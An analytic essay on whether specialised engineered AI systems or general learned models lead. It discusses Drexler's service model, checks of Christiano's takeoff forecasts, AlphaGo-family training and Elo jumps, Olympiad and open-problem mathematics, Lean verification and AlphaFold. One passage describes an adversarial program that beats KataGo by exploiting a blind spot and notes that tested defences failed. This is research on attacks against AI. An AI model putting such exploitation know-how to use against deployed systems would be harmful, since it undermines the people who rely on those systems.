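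Byrnes accepts that AI will learn most of what it knows, but doubts that an automated search will design its learning algorithm. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he argues that automated design suits programs that run quickly and are too complicated for a person to write, such as one that labels photographs. Learning algorithms can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, so a search can't try out millions of them. They also rest on a few simple principles that people can work out. People invented all the famous learning algorithms, and automated searches had mostly adjusted settings, such as the number of layers in a network that a person had designed.

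Byrnes prefers to compare the programmers' code to the human genome, and training to what a person learns in a lifetime, so the programmers take the place of evolution. This analogy is more of a problem for Clune than for Sutton, because Sutton wants people to keep building general methods and to stop building in what they know about particular tasks. The resulting AI also wouldn't be engineered in the sense that matters here, because a learning rule that works for many tasks is not task-specific structure.

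Language models can now propose a change to a learning algorithm as an engineer would, by reasoning about why it might help, without having to test millions of candidates. Neither Byrnes nor Clune discussed this possibility. If it works well, learned systems will increasingly design the learning rule, but the process will look more like Byrnes's "usual engineering approach" than like evolution.

Some learned systems still use task-specific structure, though. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same pattern detector to every part of an image. People built this in because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. AlphaFold also has task-specific structure. Such structure partly makes up for missing data, so engineering should keep its advantage longest where data are scarce or expensive. That probably describes some dangerous tasks in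 biology better than it describes programming.

### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler's route to superhuman AI doesn't need a general learner. He describes AI systems as products that people develop to perform services, such as translating a text or designing a part. A translation service could become superhuman and know a great deal about the world but still only be able to translate. He thinks the usual picture of superintelligence, a single mind pursuing its goals, comes from treating AI as a kind of person.

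The most important service is the development of new services. If a hospital wants a program to read a new type of scan, one service collects and checks old scans, others choose a design and train it, and another tests the result. The finished program only reads scans. When the hospital later wants a program to schedule operations, the same services build that too. Drexler calls the whole collection of services "comprehensive AI services". The collection is general because it can produce a system for any task, even if every system in it is narrow.

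AI research also consists of tasks, so the services can gradually automate their own improvement, which makes it recursive without any system having to rewrite itself. People can set goals and monitor the results without taking part in the fastest steps. Any technique that would let an agent improve itself would also speed up ordinary research, and Drexler expects developers to use it for that first. A general agent would then appear in a world that already had superhuman services, some of which could help control it.

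A narrow superhuman system does come first on this route, but it doesn't set off a takeoff, because it does only one of the many jobs in AI research. Suppose that research consists of five jobs that take equally long and are done one after another. An AI that does one of them instantly makes the whole process only 1.25 times as fast. The process is 1.67 times as fast with two jobs automated, 2.5 times with three, and five times with four.

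But the gains in this example get larger towards the end. Automating the fifth job removes the last human delay, so progress could speed up abruptly. Christiano argues that people won't be a sharp bottleneck by then. If their share of the work has been shrinking all along, removing them changes little. The example assumes that the last job stays as slow as ever. That seems possible for a job like running a long experiment, but an AI would have to wait for the experiment too.

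Drexler doesn't think any of this is safe. Good services could make a dangerous agent easier to build, and could also give bad actors abilities they would otherwise lack.

Drexler's report came out in early 2019, just before GPT-2. According to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, the report left readers with a picture of developers training a separate model from scratch for every task in the economy. In practice, developers train one large model on a broad range of data and then adapt it to many jobs. The general system therefore usually comes before the specialised versions, the reverse of the order that picture suggests.

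*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* credits Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a unit. Millions do run at any moment, but most of them are copies of a few models. This matters for safety because Drexler hoped that competing services would check one another, and copies of the same model are likely to share the same faults.

In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised services to come from specialised systems, and that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought. In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he says that recursive improvement is already under way through thousands of tools that each make the work a little easier. Researchers used to work out by hand the equations for training each new type of neural network. Software such as Theano automated this and helped start the deep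 learning boom. Better ways of choosing a model's training settings have often cut the resources needed for the search by a factor of ten or more.

In that essay, language models act as general interfaces to the focused tools. They work out what a person wants, choose and operate the tools, and judge the results. Drexler is willing to call the combination artificial, general and intelligent, but he maintains that no single tool needs to be general, because coordinating tools is just another task. He still sees no need to build a single powerful agent, because systems that people can inspect and steer would be equally useful and less risky.

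This keeps most of his advice but gives up much of his forecast. Coordinating any set of tools for any purpose is about as broad as a task can be, and the systems that do it are general. It may still be safer to give such a system small, well-defined jobs than to let it run a company, but that safety would then come from how people use the system rather than from the system being narrow.

### The predictions since 2021

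Yudkowsky and Christiano never settled on a bet about takeoff in their 2021 debate, but Christiano made several forecasts that people can now check.

| Christiano's forecast | How it stands in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Coding assistants improve step by step, with revenue starting below $10 million a year and then doubling annually | They improved through many versions, but revenue grew far faster |
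| Investment in AI rises steeply, eventually to trillions of dollars | The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions a year |
| The chip designer Nvidia falls behind other AI companies as rivals erode its markup | It pulled much further ahead |
| World output grows by 10% in some year before any AI catastrophe | It still grows by a few per cent |

The forecast about coding was right about the direction but much too low. Five doublings from $10 million would give $320 million in 2026. Anthropic said Claude Code, its coding assistant, was already earning at a rate of $1 billion a year in November 2025, six months after its full release. Yudkowsky had named coding as a likely place for a jump in income, but he also said five years of stagnation wouldn't surprise him, so he doesn't deserve much credit for predicting the jump.

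Christiano's clearest wrong prediction was about Nvidia. He expected competitors to catch up quickly, but in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion. One company's share price is weak evidence about takeoff, but he had used Nvidia as an example of competition reducing a lead, which is an important part of his argument. Competition has done more to reduce leads among the AI laboratories, where OpenAI's lead on ARC-AGI-3 was short.

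World output figures don't yet favor either side, because Christiano expected growth to speed up only when AI was doing a large share of the world's work, and Yudkowsky expected it never to speed up before the end of the world.

Christiano also predicted that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. In programming, AI took about five years to go from a demonstration he considered useless to systems that finish a day's work. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 took about six months, and in mathematics AI went from being weak to producing famous proofs in about three years. Both of these changes took longer than the hours or weeks Yudkowsky described, but people who had planned on a slow passage would have had little time to react.

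Drexler's forecasts are older, and the one about research has held up best. AI is automating AI research one task at a time, with many tools and people still involved. He was less accurate about agents. His report has a chapter titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", but companies now pay for general models that work alone for hours, although usually on a job a person has set. The service that develops other services also exists, since anyone can ask a language model to write a specialised program. But the language model is a general learned system, and it arrived before most of the narrow services it was supposed to grow out of.

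## What game-playing programs show

Board games are the clearest case of narrow systems arriving first. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before any language model could reliably make legal moves, and general models still play far worse than free chess programs. Engineered and learned systems have also competed at games for longer than at any other task, so researchers can check how much people had to design and how suddenly the results came.

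| Program | What people designed | What it learned | Hardware and training | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Blue (1997) | Chess patterns, search, chips | Small adjustments from game records | 480 chess chips to play | Beat Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Search, some board features, patterns for quick simulated games | To choose moves and judge positions, from human games and self-play | Months of training; 48 TPUs (Google's AI chips) to play | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
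| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules, search, network layout | The same, from self-play alone | 3 days, or 40 for a larger version; 4 TPUs to play | Beat the 2016 version 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules, search, network layout | The same, separately for chess, shogi and Go | 5,000 TPUs to generate games; 9 hours for chess | Beat the chess engine Stockfish 155–6, with 839 draws |
| MuZero (2019) | Search, network layout | Also how each game unfolds | 1,000 TPUs to generate board games | Matched AlphaZero and played 57 Atari video games |

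AlphaGo relied on people for much of its knowledge. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that trained on 30 million positions from an internet Go server to predict experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself. A separate network learned to estimate who would win. The engineers also supplied hand-made features, such as whether a move would capture stones in a "ladder", a zigzag chase across the board. These features raised accuracy at predicting expert moves only from 55.7% to 57.0%, which suggests that the network could learn most of the same information without them.

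### The AlphaGo Zero training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which starts out random. For any position, it gives a probability *p* for each possible move and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined.
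2. At every turn within a simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of *Q* + *c* × *p* × √*N* ÷ (1 + *n*). Here *Q* is the average result of that move so far, *N* is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, *n* is the number that chose this move, and *c* controls how much the search explores.
3. The search ends with a new set of probabilities, π, based on how often it chose each move. The program uses these to pick its move.
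4. After the game, training changes the network so that *p* moves closer to π, and *v* moves closer to the actual result *z*.

Leaving out a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large, the error that training reduces is:

error = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%. The search tries A first, but A keeps leading to bad positions, so 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations go to B. Training then pushes the network's probability for B towards 75%, its share of the simulations. In similar positions, the network will now favor B from the start, so the search can use its simulations to look further ahead and produce better training targets for the network. The actual wins and losses keep the network and the search from reinforcing each other's errors, at least in the positions they reach.

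This loop shows what self-improvement can look like in a narrow system. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, but the loop never changed the search, the learning rule or the network's layout, which people had chosen beforehand.

AlphaGo Zero's fast training also took much more hardware than the program needed to play a match. Yudkowsky mentioned 4 TPUs and three days of self-play when he argued that AlphaGo Zero favoured his view of takeoff, but the 4 TPUs were for playing. The AlphaGo Zero paper reports 4.9 million training games in those three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. At 200 moves a game, that would take some 1,500 machines running without a break. The strongest version had a larger network and trained for 40 days.

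AlphaZero used nearly the same loop for chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as for Go. It no longer exploited the symmetry of the Go board, which had been one of Marcus's examples of built-in knowledge. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018) reports that AlphaZero passed the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and that it examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. Each game needed its own network, so every trained system was still narrow even though the method had become more general.

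MuZero's developers also stopped giving the search the rules of the game. MuZero turns the current position into a list of numbers, then learns to predict how that list will change after a move, what reward will follow and who is likely to win. The search runs entirely on these predictions. People still had to supply the real game to practise on, including software that determined which moves were legal in the actual position and who had won. A practice environment like this is easy to provide for Go and Atari but much harder to provide for most of the tasks that worry people.

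### Whether Go was a discontinuity

The 2016 AlphaGo paper rates several Go programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means the stronger player can expect to win about 76% of games. GNU Go, a hand-written program that was among the best in 2006, rated 431. Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial programs in 2015, rated 1,929. That is a gain of about 1,500 points in nine years, or 166 a year.

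With this as the trend, it is possible to size AlphaGo's jump as AI Impacts does, by the years of earlier progress it equals.

| Version of AlphaGo | Hardware for play | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone, in years of progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2015 | 1 graphics chip (GPU) | 2,181 | 1.5 |
| October 2015 | 2 GPUs | 2,738 | 5 |
| October 2015 | 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 6 |
| October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,140 | 7 |
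| March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 11 |

Computer Go seems to have jumped six or seven years ahead of its earlier trend in late 2015, and was about ten years ahead by the match against Lee Sedol. These figures are rough because GNU Go ran on much weaker hardware than Crazy Stone, and ratings from games between programs tend to exaggerate differences in strength.

Whether AlphaGo arrived early also depends on which trend it is compared with. Go programs improved very quickly after 2006, when Crazy Stone and others began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many random games. Progress then slowed. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), the policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was about a year too early. AlphaGo was roughly on time by that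 trend, but it would have been much more surprising to someone who had updated the forecast in 2014, after the slowdown.

Hardware explains part of the jump. Going from 8 GPUs to 176 added 250 points, about a fifth of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone. With a single GPU most of the lead disappears, but that comparison is slightly unfair because AlphaGo's networks needed GPUs to keep up with the search, and Crazy Stone couldn't have used them. It's harder to say how much of the jump came from spending on research and training. Rémi Coulom wrote Crazy Stone largely by himself, while the AlphaGo paper has 20 authors and training the networks took about a month on 50 GPUs. This fits Christiano's view that Go was a neglected field until a large laboratory took it up.

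It doesn't explain the later gains, however. In October 2017, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 while using a twelfth as many chips for play as the version that beat Lee Sedol. That was a gain of more than 900 points a year, over five times the old rate, and DeepMind had already been spending heavily on Go before the faster gains began. Better design must have contributed a good deal, though AlphaGo Zero also did far more of its computation in training.

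It is unclear whether AlphaZero was another discontinuity. AI Impacts had heard that it was, at least in playing several games with the same system, but had not investigated. It asked whether anyone had put much effort into that measure before. A program can easily jump ahead of the past trend on a measure that nobody was trying to improve.

### Where engineering still helps

Learning replaced much of the engineering in game-playing programs, but people later put some of it back. David Wu's KataGo, an open-source Go program, trains by self-play like AlphaGo Zero. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Wu reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. ELF had needed thousands of GPUs for about two weeks.

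Wu estimated how much each of his main changes sped up learning. Several would work in other games, and together they made training about 3.6 times as fast. Others were specific to Go. Giving the network information about ladders and similar facts made training about 1.55 times as fast, and training it to predict who would own each point on the board made it another 1.65 times as fast. Together, the Go-specific changes gave a speedup of about 2.6 times, so the hand-made knowledge that AlphaGo Zero's developers had discarded still cut the computation needed by more than half. That saving mattered much more to Wu, who had few chips, than to DeepMind, which had thousands. A small group trying to build a dangerous narrow system would also have few chips, which is one reason not to dismiss engineering.

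All these programs also still use a search procedure that people designed. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo and more than 2,000 points below the full program. Training can replace some of this search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that a DeepMind chess network with 270 million parameters reached a rating of 2,895 on Lichess, a chess website, without any search. But the network learned by imitating Stockfish's evaluations, which Stockfish produces by searching.

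Stockfish now combines engineering with learning. It used to judge positions with hand-written rules, as Deep Blue did, but its developers replaced these with a neural network while keeping largely the same search. The strongest chess program is no longer the one that relies most on learning. In April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Stockfish was rated 3652 on a list that compares chess engines, against 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

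### Beating superhuman Go programs

A program can be superhuman against every normal opponent and still lose to an unusual one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but amateurs could beat it easily.

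The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo seems to misjudge how safe a ring-shaped group is, and doesn't react until it is too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player who worked on the study, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games with no help from a computer during play.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against this attack in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024): training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

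The blind spot that Wang and colleagues found in KataGo weakens the case that a narrow system could take on all of humanity's defences, because defenders could look for a similar one. But they would need a lot of practice against the system to find it. The researchers could play KataGo as often as they liked, while people who face a secret military system or a new cyberweapon usually can't practise against it. A tool for attacking software also doesn't have to be reliable, since one success in a hundred tries may be enough.

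### General language models at chess and Go

Language models have improved quickly at chess from a very low level. *LLM CHESS* (2025) estimated a rating of about 758 for OpenAI's o3 at a low reasoning setting, only slightly above an average player. That year, o3 won a tournament for general models on Kaggle, a platform for AI competitions. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura said o3 won the final because its opponent, xAI's Grok, "made so many mistakes", according to the BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*.

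*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) has the strongest recent results. It measures playing strength on the Lichess scale for fast games.

| Player | Rating, October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Leela's network, without search | 2987 |
| Median human grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen, a small language model joined to Leela's network | 2697 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
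| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Queen's language model alone | 514 |

A median grandmaster could therefore expect to score about 95% against Gemini, and Leela's network about 99%. With search, Leela would be stronger still. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) points out that Queen's rating rests on only 32 games, all against engines, so the exact numbers are uncertain. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) found Gemini 3.1 Pro about level with Stockfish limited to a 2200 rating, but Gemini was choosing from moves that an engine had suggested. OpenAI and Google now have newer models, which may well play better.

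Queen combines a language model with a narrow expert, the chess network Leela. Bhaskar and colleagues trained connecting layers that let the language model read Leela's internal representation of the board, so that Queen could explain its moves in words. Novaknown observes that Queen plays 290 points worse than Leela's network does by itself. Queen's explanations also scored lower than GPT-5.6's on whether their chess ideas made sense, though GPT-5.6 was the judge.

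Skill at chess is a poor guide to a model's other abilities. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each pair of leading models from early 2026 played 40 games. A model received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and lost the game if it failed four times to give a legal move. On a scale that sets the weakest model at zero, Gemini 3 Pro rated 1325 and o3 rated 1009. Claude Opus 4.5 rated only 236, though it was among the best models in the world at programming at the time. Even an old model can play well with the right training data. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct played at around 1700 just by predicting the next move in the text of a game.

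Unfamiliar positions are hard for people too. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 new positions that each have a single best move. No leading model reached 40% when the test came out in December. Epoch AI also gave five people a slightly harder sample. Four, with over-the-board ratings from 1700 to 2400, scored between 47% and 75%. The fifth, with an online rating of 2000, scored 40%.

There is less evidence for Go, but the gap looks at least as wide. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes language models that had extra training on Go and kept their general abilities. The best model chose good moves 88.6% of the time on a test based on KataGo. That was just ahead of a network that imitates top amateur players, and about 2.6 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But choosing single moves is much easier than winning a game against KataGo. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing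 Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested programs found with the help of language models on a smaller, 13×13 board. They scored below 5% against KataGo in most of the tests, even though KataGo was limited to between 1 and 200 simulations a move.

*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) attributes the difference to how the systems play. Stockfish evaluates millions of positions a second, while a language model relies on recognising patterns and reasoning about a few moves. A general model that can use a computer could run Stockfish and play as well as it does. So the ratings measure what general models can do unaided, which matters less as people give them tools.

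### Why the long lead has been harmless

Chess programs have played better chess than general AI for nearly three decades without threatening anyone, because winning at chess gives a program no power over anything else. Their record is good evidence that a narrow system can arrive first and stay ahead, but it doesn't show how much harm a narrow system could do at a task that matters more.

The engines haven't become general either. Ten years after AlphaGo, stronger Go programs still only play Go. This seems to count against one of the reasons AI Impacts says people give for thinking intelligence is simple, that the mental moves needed for Go might be most of what a large class of intellectual work requires. People have applied the methods behind these programs to other fields. Moufarek and Bolton (2026) credit DeepMind's work on games with helping to solve protein structure prediction, but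 researchers had to build a new system for that, with new data and a different design.

Chess probably also exaggerates how long a narrow lead would last elsewhere. It has exact rules, a clear winner and an unlimited supply of practice games, which suit a specialised program. AI companies also have little reason to train general models to match Stockfish, which anyone can download for free. They would have much more reason to train them for a task that was worth billions of dollars or gave a military advantage.

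## Specialised systems against general models in mathematics, biology and computer security

General models have already overtaken specialised ones at some tasks that matter more than chess. They took about a year and a half to do so at Olympiad mathematics. In computer security, the leading specialised systems contained language models, so it's hard to say which kind of system overtook the other. Biology looks more like chess, because specialised systems have led at predicting protein shapes for six years and probably still do.

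### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six very hard problems, each worth seven points. In January 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, a specialised system that solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems, while GPT-4, a general model, solved none.

That July the company tried two specialised systems on the new Olympiad problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 students solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting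 and arranging things.

AlphaProof uses AlphaZero's training method on proofs instead of board games. In place of the rules of Go it has Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Training worked like this:

1. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. A second network searched for a proof or disproof of each one, step by step.
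3. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, training strengthened the choices that had led to it, so the network could go on to harder problems.

AlphaProof kept training during the contest, generating variations of the contest problems and training on them until it could solve the originals.

AlphaGeometry 2 had more hand-made structure. A rule-based engine works out what follows from a diagram, and a language model suggests additions to it when the engine gets stuck. For the 2024 problem, the system added a point that formed a right angle, which created several pairs of similar triangles for the engine to use. The solution took 19 seconds.

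These results needed a good deal of human help, because experts had to translate the contest problems into formal language by hand. The systems also took up to three days on some problems. Both contained language models, so even in 2024 the results did not come from engineering alone.

A year later general models did better with much less structure. A version of Gemini with Deep Think officially reached the gold-medal standard, scoring 35 points. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). OpenAI's model solved the same five problems and got the same score (Willison, 2025).

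Gemini's result relied on more than general ability, though. Google DeepMind gave it extra training on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and general tips on Olympiad questions. In Ngo's terms, this is partly the task-based approach applied to a general model. But Gemini no longer needed hand translation, a formal language or days of searching, and the score was seven points higher.

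By 2026 the maths Olympiad was too easy to separate the best systems. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, got a perfect score that July. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Наздогнав людей* (2026) that only seven of the 666 students did as well, and that Huawei also announced a perfect score. An investor who tried the problems on four other systems reported 42 out of 42 for each. One of the four came from Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics, so specialists could still match the general models on this contest but were no longer ahead.

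### Open problems in 2026

General models have made much more progress than any specialised system on open problems, which professional mathematicians have failed to solve, sometimes for generations. Olympiad problems, by contrast, have known solutions that a clever teenager can find in an hour or two.

Specialised systems had made some discoveries earlier. DeepMind built AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaZero, to find faster ways of multiplying grids of numbers. In 2022 it found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids with 47 multiplications instead of 49, in a restricted kind of arithmetic. It could not work on other kinds of problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics, all from one unreleased model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of them, includes a faster method for multiplying very large grids. Doubling the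 side of the grid multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the new method, compared with 8 with the one taught in schools.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release within days in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and many of the 372 results were partial. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, so the model completely solved roughly 6% of the problems it tried. Each result took an average of about three hours of the computing an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscriber gets, which Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly to cost $100 to $1,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which are often easier to find by searching.

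OpenAI's system also had very little task-specific structure. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says almost all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt. AlphaProof, by comparison, needed its own training run, a formal version of every question and days of search. We don't know how much mathematics OpenAI's model was trained on, but people wrote little of whatever structure it has for proving theorems.

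One of the October results came close to the Riemann hypothesis, which makes Alpöge's proof in November look a little less abrupt. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians had long known that the important zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the line at ½. Until October, nobody could rule out zeros from more than a thin region at the edges of the strip. OpenAI's model proved that there are none above ⅞ and, by symmetry, none below ⅛, which ruled out a quarter of the strip.

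This matters because the zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. Ignoring some smaller factors, the number of primes below *x* can differ from the standard estimate by at most this much:

- *x*^(7/8), from the October result
- *x*^(1/2), from the full Riemann hypothesis

For *x* = 10¹⁶, the first is 10¹⁴ and the second is 10⁸, a million times smaller. So a large part of the problem remained in October, and Alpöge and Claude finished it about six weeks later. The two proofs came from different companies, which again suggests that no laboratory was far ahead. But OpenAI said the October result took more than its standard procedure, so that result is a poor guide to what the model could do for a few hundred dollars.

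The best overall count comes from the AI risk researcher Damon Binder, writing as djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. He ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. In a passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), he attributes 88 of the 95 top-300 problems resolved in 2026 to AI systems or people working with them, and the other seven to people working alone. Mentions are a crude measure of a problem's importance, and the figures don't separate what AI did alone from what it did with help. Even so, general models produced a change from a handful of such problems in a good year to dozens in six months, which would be a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

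### What Lean contributes

Lean is an engineered tool with no learning in it. Its core program checks that each step in a proof follows from earlier steps by a small set of logical rules that its designers wrote. Its library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that a new proof can cite without proving them again. More than 700 people have contributed to Mathlib (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

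Lean checks proofs but doesn't find them. It gives AI a reliable score to train against, as it did for AlphaProof, and lets people trust a proof that nobody has read. The first version of Alpöge's proof, for example, ran to 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at a line a second, day and night.

Writing proofs in Lean used to be so slow that it was rarely practical. Even with other proof checkers, people took about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, according to Hales. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal model had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, congratulated the company. Buzzard had been working on his own formal proof of the theorem.

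A check in Lean has limits, and another of Buzzard's posts, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), explains them with Fermat's theorem. The theorem concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and any whole number *n* of 3 or more:

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

If someone types this into Lean in the obvious way, the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean won't accept any proof of it, so somebody will notice the mistake. A slip that made the theorem too easy would be worse, because Lean would accept a proof of the wrong statement.

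OpenAI's release had a milder problem. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI also had to withdraw three papers over a sign error that people missed before publication. None of the three had Lean code, which would have caught the error.

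Alpöge's proof passed much stricter tests. The Lean and Mathlib communities list four: experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, which addresses the worry that Lean itself might have a bug. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logged the results as they came in. One independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

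The general model found the proof, and Lean, an engineered tool, made it credible within a day. I still count this as a win for general models, because Lean had existed for 13 years without anyone using it to settle a problem of this size.

### The shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Every two years a contest called CASP asks research teams to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 got a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The score is an average of four percentages:

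score = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) ÷ 4

Here *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids predicted to within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their correct position, *P*₂ the percentage within two, and so on. A prediction with 75% of its amino acids within one ångström, 95% within two and all of them within four would score 92.5. Researchers generally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

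AlphaFold made one of the clearest jumps of any narrow system, in predicting protein structures. On the hardest group of proteins, the best median scores had stayed around 40 or below for a decade. The first AlphaFold raised them to about 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised them to 87 in 2020. The earlier trend was too flat to give a meaningful estimate of how many years of progress this jump represents.

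AlphaFold 2 learned its skill from about 170,000 measured structures, but its designers also built in a lot of what biologists knew:

- It compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together over the course of evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.
- It keeps a table of how each pair of amino acids is related, and updates the table three amino acids at a time. If A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C.
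- It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that it can move and turn in space, and gives the same answer however the whole protein is rotated.

In 2022, researchers at Meta tried a less engineered approach with ESMFold, which used a language model trained on protein sequences and didn't compare each protein with its evolutionary relatives. It ran much faster than AlphaFold 2 but was less accurate, so the hand-designed structure was still useful.

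AlphaFold 3 (2024) simplified its predecessor's comparison of related proteins and stopped treating a protein as a set of rigid pieces. It starts from a random cloud of atoms and gradually moves them into place, and it learns from examples that rotating a molecule doesn't change its structure. It can also handle DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaZero had similarly dropped the built-in symmetry of the Go board. Sutton's lesson about hand-made knowledge seems to hold within this specialised field, even though no general model has replaced the specialised ones.

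### Why the data favour specialists in biology

AlphaFold relies on patterns across thousands of related protein sequences and on the measured positions of atoms. A general model has read a great deal about proteins, but textbooks and papers rarely include this information. Mathematics and programming are different because people write out proofs and programs in full, so a general model can learn from them directly.

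Data on proteins are also slow to collect. Measuring one structure can take months in a laboratory, whereas AlphaProof could try millions of problems and have every attempt checked exactly. With less data to learn from, protein models rely more on knowledge that their designers build in.

Head-to-head tests are rare because the two kinds of system take different inputs. The Virology Capabilities Test, released in April 2025, asks about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. AlphaFold can't take the test because it doesn't accept questions as input, and a general model without tools can do little of what AlphaFold does, so I don't think any single score could rank the two kinds of system.

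Most of the useful evidence from 2025 therefore comes from combinations of general and specialised systems. In one study, researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub had a team of GPT-4o agents plan the design of nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against new variants of the Covid-19 virus, as a human researcher would have. The agents chose AlphaFold and two other specialised programs to make the predictions. They produced 92 designs, two of which bound better to recent variants in the laboratory.

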